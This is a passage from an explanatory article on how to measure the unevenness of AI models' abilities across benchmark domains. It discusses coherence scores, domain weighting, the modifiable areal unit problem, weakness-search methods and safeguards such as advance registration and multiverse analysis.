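The coherence score is most sensitive near zero, where raising one domain from 0% to 1% adds 13 points. Hendrycks and colleagues award only whole points, each worth 10% of a domain, so their data are too coarse to separate 0% from 1%.

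Fourati sees support for the measure in two harder tests. GPT-5 Pro scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24 than to its ordinary average. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7. This is weak evidence, because scores depend on how hard a test's makers chose to make it. Scores on an easier set of puzzles could have matched the ordinary average instead.

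#### A check on 17 benchmarks

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmark results that Google had published for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score, 67. The table adds results for two of the other models, calculated from the same published scores.

| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 61.0 | 67 |
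| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 10.8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 16.8 | 40 |

GPT-5.1 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary average but lower on coherence. The reversal depends on one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can understand what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 would lead on both measures. The coherence score is useful to someone who needs a model to operate a computer because it makes a serious weakness easier to notice.

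But a low score can also mean that a test is very hard. GPT-5.1's best result was 94% on AIME 2025 and its worst was 1% on MathArena Apex, though both consist of math contest problems. Removing Apex would raise the model's ordinary average by less than 4 points and its coherence score by about 11. A measure that gives extra weight to weaknesses is therefore more sensitive to whether a particular hard test is included. Fourati acknowledges that any such score describes only the benchmarks it combines.

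The same problem arises inside domains. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for speech recognition, two thirds of the marks for its voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of these parts would be close to zero. Deciding which skills may compensate for one another therefore also means deciding how finely to divide them.

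### Giving domains different weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that abilities more central to intelligence should count more. For example, a slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience.

Reynolds calculates each weight from two numbers:

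wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

*gᵢ* reflects how strongly an ability is related to general intelligence in people, and *sᵢ* is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Each set is scaled to add up to 1. Reynolds suggests trying values of λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reporting the resulting range of scores alongside the equal-weight score.

An example set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed. These weights fit poorly with the argument for them, because storage gets less than the 10% it has under equal weighting, so a model loses fewer points for having no long-term memory. With these weights, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 57 to about 64, but its weighted standard deviation would barely change, from 31.3 to 30.5.

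Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and would replace them as evidence from AI systems became available. Researchers could impair one of an AI's abilities, such as memory, and measure how much the others declined. That would be better evidence of which abilities are central to an AI than correlations between people's abilities.

Reynolds also wants testers to repeat the tests after one, three and seven days, and with tools such as search removed. The proposed profile stability index is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between a model's original and repeated domain scores. If every score fell by half, the model's average and spread would also halve, but the index would still be at its maximum of 1 because the model's relative strengths would be the same. Reynolds therefore recommends reporting the change in the average as well.

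### Five domains instead of ten

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes LAPITHS, a framework for checking claims that an AI system thinks like a person. One part of the framework measures generality with five domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language, and sensory and motor abilities. A system gets 1 for a domain it covers, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The average of the first four domains makes up half the generality score, and the score for sensory and motor abilities makes up the other half.

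They applied it to Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on human decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur works only with text. It got 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and 0 for the other two domains, which gives

0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

If all five domains counted equally, its score would be 0.6. Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights of the framework's main parts by 30% and found that Centaur's overall result stayed fairly stable, but they did not vary the half-and-half split within generality in those checks.

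The three-point scale can show that a system lacks an ability altogether, but it hides differences between systems that have it. A model that can do school arithmetic and one that can do research mathematics might both score 1.

The five domains also leave out memory and speed, which Da Pelo and colleagues expect to capture in a separate comparison with human performance. Researchers may have good reasons to measure memory separately, but removing the four domains that correspond to memory and speed would make GPT-5's profile look stronger and more even. Its average would rise from 57 to 77, and its standard deviation would fall from 31.3 to 22.1.

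### Rating each question on several scales

All these schemes assign each test to a domain, although many questions require several abilities. A problem about inheritance may require both legal knowledge and arithmetic. Morris and colleagues point to an alternative from Zhou and colleagues (2025), who rate each question's demands on many scales of cognitive difficulty. A model's profile then shows the level of demand it can handle on each scale, instead of its percentage of correct answers in each domain.

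A simplified, invented example shows the advantage. Suppose every question in a law test and a chemistry test requires level 3 knowledge. Level 1 calculation is enough for 80% of the law questions but only 20% of the chemistry questions, and the rest require level 3. A model that can handle knowledge up to level 4 and calculation up to level 2 would score 80% in law and 20% in chemistry. The subject scores suggest that the model is bad at chemistry, while the ratings show that it struggles with hard calculation in both subjects. Changing the mix of questions would change the subject scores but not the two ability levels.

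This works only if the questions combine the demands in different ways. If every question with hard calculation also required expert knowledge, a tester could not tell which demand caused a failure. Errors in the ratings could also make an ability look stronger or weaker than it is.

The choice of scales still affects the spread, as does the choice of domains. Each level also needs to mean the same thing on every scale. If most adults have level 3 knowledge but only specialists can manage level 3 calculation, a model at level 3 on both scales is uneven by human standards. Testing people on the same questions could show how rare each level is and make the scales comparable.

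### Do human abilities fit AI systems?

Abilities that are separate in people may not be separate in AI systems. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on human scores, and language models' scores did not fit the structure that Ilić and Gignac expected from theories of human intelligence.

Models can also have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. People usually build knowledge by storing what they learn, but GPT-5 scored 90% in general knowledge and 0% in long-term storage. It acquired its knowledge during training and could not add to it afterwards. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for tasks involving individual letters, such as finding the missing letter in a word. A short test that reliably indicates a broad ability in people may therefore be misleading when given to a model.

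The Google DeepMind researchers accept much of this objection. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit the taxonomy. But they aim to describe what a system can do compared with people, whatever processes it uses. A system that is very weak in one of the ten faculties will probably fail at some practical tasks most people can do. Morris and colleagues likewise define unevenness by comparison with people, so human abilities are a natural starting point.

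This reply justifies using human abilities as a checklist of where AI falls short. The checklist needs to cover what people can do, but the abilities on it don't have to be statistically separate in models. Researchers still have to show that a low score on each test predicts failure at real tasks, as the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge.

The reply is less convincing for methods that assume AI abilities depend on one another as human abilities do. Reynolds bases weights partly on correlations between human abilities, and Fourati defends the coherence measure partly by arguing that weak memory or slow processing limits reasoning in people. These relationships might also hold in AI systems, but only tests on AI systems can establish that.

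Comparing AI with people also does not settle how many domains a profile should have. According to Reynolds, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as separate domains. Combining the two would raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 61 and lower its standard deviation from 31.3 to 28.8. Someone comparing AI with people has good reason to test both, but could reasonably count them as one domain or two.

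## Domains defined to fit the result, and the checks against it

An analyst who has already seen the scores can pick whichever of several reasonable lists of domains gives the answer they want, and every score in the resulting profile can still be accurate. The analyst may not mean to mislead anyone, since people easily mistake a striking pattern produced by their grouping for a discovery.

In the extreme case, the analyst sorts the questions by whether the model answered them correctly. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The analyst puts those 700 in one domain and the other 300 in a second, and gives the domains plausible names, such as "applied" and "abstract". The domain scores are 100% and 0%, and their standard deviation is 50 points, the highest possible for percentages.

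New questions would expose the problem, but repeating the same ones might not, because a model that answers consistently would score 100% and 0% again. If the domain names have nothing to do with why the model failed, new questions sorted by name would give scores of about 70% in both domains. If the model really is worse at abstract questions, a gap would remain, but it would be much smaller than 100 points.

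### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied this problem for decades under the name *modifiable areal unit problem*. Statistics about areas depend on boundaries that people could have drawn differently. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the name to a 1979 study by Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor. Across Iowa's 99 counties, they found a correlation of 0.35 between the Republican share of the vote and the share of people over 65. When they merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways, the correlation ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

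*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a chapter of a 1998 geography thesis, describes a similar experiment with simulated data on the same map. The starting correlation was again 0.35, and a computer randomly merged the counties 1,000 times for each number of zones.

| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
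| 30 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 20 | −0.26 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 10 | −0.76 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

These figures come from a pair of variables chosen for its extreme results, yet most of the random maps with ten zones gave correlations between about −0.3 and 0.7. An analyst would seldom get −0.76 or 0.90 from one map picked at random, but could report either after looking through all 1,000. Geographers can also search for extremes directly. *Unconstrained Zone Design*, a slide from the University of Leeds, sets the task of drawing regions in Leeds and Bradford that maximise, and then minimise, the correlation between unemployment and the ethnic minority share of the population.

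People who group test questions have even more freedom than people who draw zones on a map, because zones usually have to be made of neighbouring areas and test questions have no fixed neighbours.

Averages and spreads depend on boundaries too. In Wong's example, 69% of people in Washington, D.C. were non-white. The average non-white share was 72% across the city's 188 census tracts but 56% across its 27 postal areas. Splitting the tracts into 433 smaller units raised the standard deviation of the share slightly, from 0.327 to 0.344.

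King (1996), in *Why context should not count*, argues that results depend on boundaries because of the statistics researchers choose. If people's votes stay the same, redrawing electoral districts can't change a party's nationwide share of the vote, but it can change the average of its district shares. Researchers who want to avoid this problem should therefore use statistics like the nationwide share.

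Overall accuracy is a statistic of this kind. But King adds that such statistics are no use for studying the effects of the boundaries, so overall accuracy can't replace a measure of the spread between domains.

### Searching for weak areas

Some methods search a model's results for the areas where it does worst, which also means choosing groups after seeing scores. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the extreme case of grouping questions by their scores. A language model first describes the skill each question requires. The method then groups questions with similar descriptions and divides each group into smaller ones, forming a tree from the whole benchmark down to single questions.

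The method uses the model's scores only after the tree is complete. Starting at the top, it tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a group as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also significantly below the threshold. If a model struggles with abstract algebra but does well in basic arithmetic, for example, it won't report the broader group that contains both. On the mathematics test MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

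The method groups questions without using the scores, so it can't sort the right answers into one domain and the wrong answers into another. But it can still report weaknesses that are due to chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% in each of 100 groups of 50 questions. If the threshold is 70% and each test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the method will report about five groups as weaknesses. The model's average score in those groups will be about 56%, but on new questions from the same groups it will be about 70%.

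Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for the number of tests, and say users can allow for it when choosing the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 60% would flag fewer than one group in a thousand, but it would also usually miss a group with a true accuracy of 58%.

Openshaw describes the same problem with maps in *Developing GIS relevant zone based spatial analysis methods*. If someone tests 1,000 zones for unusual values at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant even when the data are random. To check whether a pattern is meaningful, Openshaw suggests repeating the whole search many times on randomly distributed data. An analyst could do the same with a benchmark by repeatedly shuffling the right and wrong marks among the questions and rerunning the search. If the shuffled marks often produce weaknesses as severe as the original ones, the search has found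 no good evidence of a real weakness.

Questions held out of the search provide a more direct check. Zeng and colleagues split each benchmark at random, used one part to find weak groups, and placed the questions from the other part in the tree by the skill they required. Many of the weaknesses were real, because the models' accuracy on the new questions in weak groups was generally below the threshold. The same was true when the researchers found the weak groups with MATH and took the new questions from another test, CollegeMath.

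Held-out questions can't reveal a fault in the scoring, because they are scored the same way. When Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, GPT-4 ranked far below two much weaker models on a group of sensitive requests. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. GPT-4 would probably rank low again with new votes, but because of voters' preferences rather than a lack of skill.

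A list of a model's worst groups is a poor basis for measuring spread, even when every weakness is real, because it leaves out most of the areas where the model does not fail.

### How both sides can support their case

People disagree about whether AI systems' skills will remain uneven, and either side can choose domains that support its view. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, for example, GPT-5's scores are more uneven than GPT-4's, and both models score zero for long-term memory storage. Someone who expects unevenness to fade could merge storage with retrieval and working memory. The standard deviation of the domain scores would then be about 28 points for both models, and GPT-5's zero would be hidden in a combined memory score of 27%.

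Someone who expects unevenness to last could define each new failure as a domain. Suppose they test every new model on 1,000 tasks and make the ten worst into domains. One model fails completely at 200 tasks, and its successor fails completely at only 20. The ten domains score zero both times, although the number of failures has fallen by 90%. A profile built this way could look uneven for as long as models fail at ten or more tasks.

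Both choices can be reasonable, since psychologists have grounds for treating some kinds of memory as one ability, and a newly discovered failure may matter a great deal to users. They become a problem when the analyst chooses the domain because of its score. A useful test is whether the analyst would have defined the domain the same way if the result had been the opposite.

### Fixing the domains and questions in advance

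In *advance registration*, testers publish a dated plan before anyone tests the model. The plan lists the domains, questions, scoring rules, formula for spread, and any weights used to limit the effect of duplicate tests. Readers can then see whether someone changed the domains after seeing the scores or left out a bad result, which developers can do when they choose which benchmarks to show.

A registered plan should explain why each domain is separate from the others, because registering a poor list of domains doesn't improve it. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, argue that the best defence against arbitrary units is a clear theoretical reason for choosing them. For example, testers might separate storage from retrieval because a model that can look up old facts may still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

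Registering the domains before a new model's release is not enough if the testers chose them using an older model's scores. Suppose they use the two domains from the extreme case, in which the old model scored 100% and 0%. If a new model answers 80% of the questions correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the old model's, it would score about 80% in both domains, and its skills would appear perfectly even. Real models share many mistakes, so measured unevenness would fall less, but the fall would still exaggerate any improvement.

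Openshaw's rule requires researchers to form a hypothesis before they know anything about the data used to test it. This is hard to follow strictly in AI, where the weaknesses of earlier models are widely known. Testing both the old and new models on new questions solves much of the problem, because neither model's results on those questions influenced the choice of domains.

Both models should also answer the same questions. Otherwise a change in spread may come from a new version of a test, or from an unusually hard set of law questions that only one model answered. The groups must stay the same too, which rules out drawing them separately for each model, as the Harmony method does.

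Keeping the questions fixed creates other problems. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, so testers should keep at least some of them private. Testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions to prove later that they didn't change them. Scores can also saturate, which hides gaps that harder questions might still show. Including questions well beyond the old model's ability delays this.

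### Trying every defensible grouping

Analysts can also calculate the spread under every grouping they consider defensible and report all the results. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis*, and a chart of the results in order of size is called a *specification curve*. Wong describes a similar approach in geography, which is to repeat an analysis with different boundaries and report the range of results.

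The table does this for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. It shows standard deviations in percentage points, with every domain weighted equally, and is sorted from the largest rise to the largest fall.

| Domains counted | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without vision and hearing | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| Vision and hearing merged | 26.7 | 32.6 |
| All ten | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| Without speed | 28.3 | 31.6 |
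| Storage and retrieval merged | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| Storage, retrieval and working memory merged | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| Without any memory domain or speed | 32.1 | 22.1 |

Six of the seven groupings show a rise in unevenness, though one rise is less than half a point. The seventh shows a fall, but it leaves out memory and speed, where GPT-5 improved least. That grouping is useful for studying the other six domains, but it doesn't support a claim that GPT-5's skills became more even overall.

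The number of groupings that agree can be misleading, because an analyst could add several near-copies of a favoured grouping, and every grouping in the table relies on the same underlying scores. Including every possible grouping would not be sensible either, since there are 115,975 ways to sort ten domains into groups. Analysts still have to decide which groupings are defensible, ideally before seeing the scores.

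Checking a result against just one alternative grouping is weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the grouping. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, two variables had a negative relationship across individual locations but a positive one under most of the larger groupings. An analyst who compared two of the larger groupings could easily have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that the choice of units didn't affect the result.

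### Independent labels

Even with a fixed list of domains, an analyst can affect the result by choosing where to put ambiguous questions. A question about inheritance shares could go under law if the model got it right and under mathematics if it got it wrong. Testers can prevent this by having several people label the questions without seeing any scores, then reporting how often the labelers agreed.

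*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used three language models for a similar job, assigning each of its 67 text-only creativity tests to one of six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, STEM, stories, figurative language and humour. The models used each test's title, task description, example prompts and scoring method, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced it. A majority vote decided the domain, and the lead authors settled difficult cases.

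Agreement between pairs of models averaged about 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If the six domains were equally common, raters choosing at random would agree one sixth of the time. A kappa of 0.85 would then mean that two models agreed on 87.5% of the tests.

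This agreement is high, but it has limits. The models labelled whole tests, so a test that mixed humour with storytelling still had to go in one domain. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. Beaty and colleagues do not report hiding scores from the raters, and benchmark papers' abstracts often mention how well models did.

Agreement on labels also doesn't show that the domains are separate skills. Across 83 models, a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the six domain scores. The labels might be consistent because stories and jokes are easy to tell apart, even if mostly the same models are good at both. Model rankings still differed somewhat between domains. For example, Kimi K2.5 ranked first in problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any other domain.

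### Publishing the mark for every question

If testers publish only domain averages, readers can merge domains but can't move questions between them. Publishing the score for every question lets them try their own groupings, estimate the noise and find domain labels that favour one result. Beaty and colleagues released the models' responses, the judges' verdicts and the domain assigned to each test, so a reader who disagrees with an assignment can recalculate the profile.

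Readers can't tell from published marks whether a developer ran other tests and didn't report them. Published marks also make it easier to search for a striking grouping, so anyone who finds one should test it on new questions before relying on it. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, but if testers released only the marks and labels, nobody else could check the labels.

### Abilities that a fixed list misses

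A fixed list of domains can become outdated. Testers who registered a list before models could operate computers might have left out computer use, so their profile would now omit an important skill and any weakness in it. Keeping the list fixed would make comparisons consistent but less relevant to what people use models for.

Testers can deal with this by reporting results on both a fixed set of domains, which shows whether unevenness has changed across the same skills, and a changing set, which shows where current models are strong or weak. When they add a domain to the changing set, they should also test older models on it. This may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn a model, which is a good reason to include models that anyone can download.

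Users' experience can help testers decide what to add. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured unevenness with the unevenness people notice when they use it. A large difference may mean that the benchmarks don't represent real tasks, or that people don't know how to prompt the model well.

### Comparing two generations

A team could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before testing the new model, register the domains, the reasons for them, the main grouping and any alternatives. Do not use the old model's scores to choose them.
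2. Write new questions, and have at least two people label them without seeing any scores. Report how often the labels agree.
3. Give both models the same questions, with the same tools and settings.
4. Put the scores on a human scale, subtract the noise, and calculate the change in spread with its standard error.
5. Repeat the calculation for every registered alternative.
6. Publish the mark for every question. List weaknesses discovered later separately, with scores for both models.

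Suppose a team registers six domains with 400 questions each. For simplicity, assume people's scores have the same average and standard deviation in every domain, so the models' percentages can be compared directly.

| Domain | Old model (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 82 | 94 |
| Knowledge | 78 | 92 |
| Mathematics | 75 | 90 |
| Coding | 70 | 88 |
| Vision | 55 | 80 |
| Remembering earlier sessions | 30 | 34 |

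After the team subtracts the noise, the standard deviation rises from 19.4 points for one model to 22.8 for the other. If the chance errors in the two models' scores are independent, this 3.4-point rise has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

The team also registered two alternatives. Merging knowledge with memory of earlier sessions gives a standard deviation of 12.2 points for both models. Without memory of earlier sessions, the standard deviation falls from 10.2 points for the old model to 5.2 for the new one. The team should report all three results and explain that they differ because the new model's other five skills are closer together, but its memory of earlier sessions has barely improved.

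A month after release, users notice that the new model often misreads clocks. The team writes a test, and the new model scores 25% and the old one 10%. The team adds clock reading to the changing list as an improving weakness, and the registered result stays the same.
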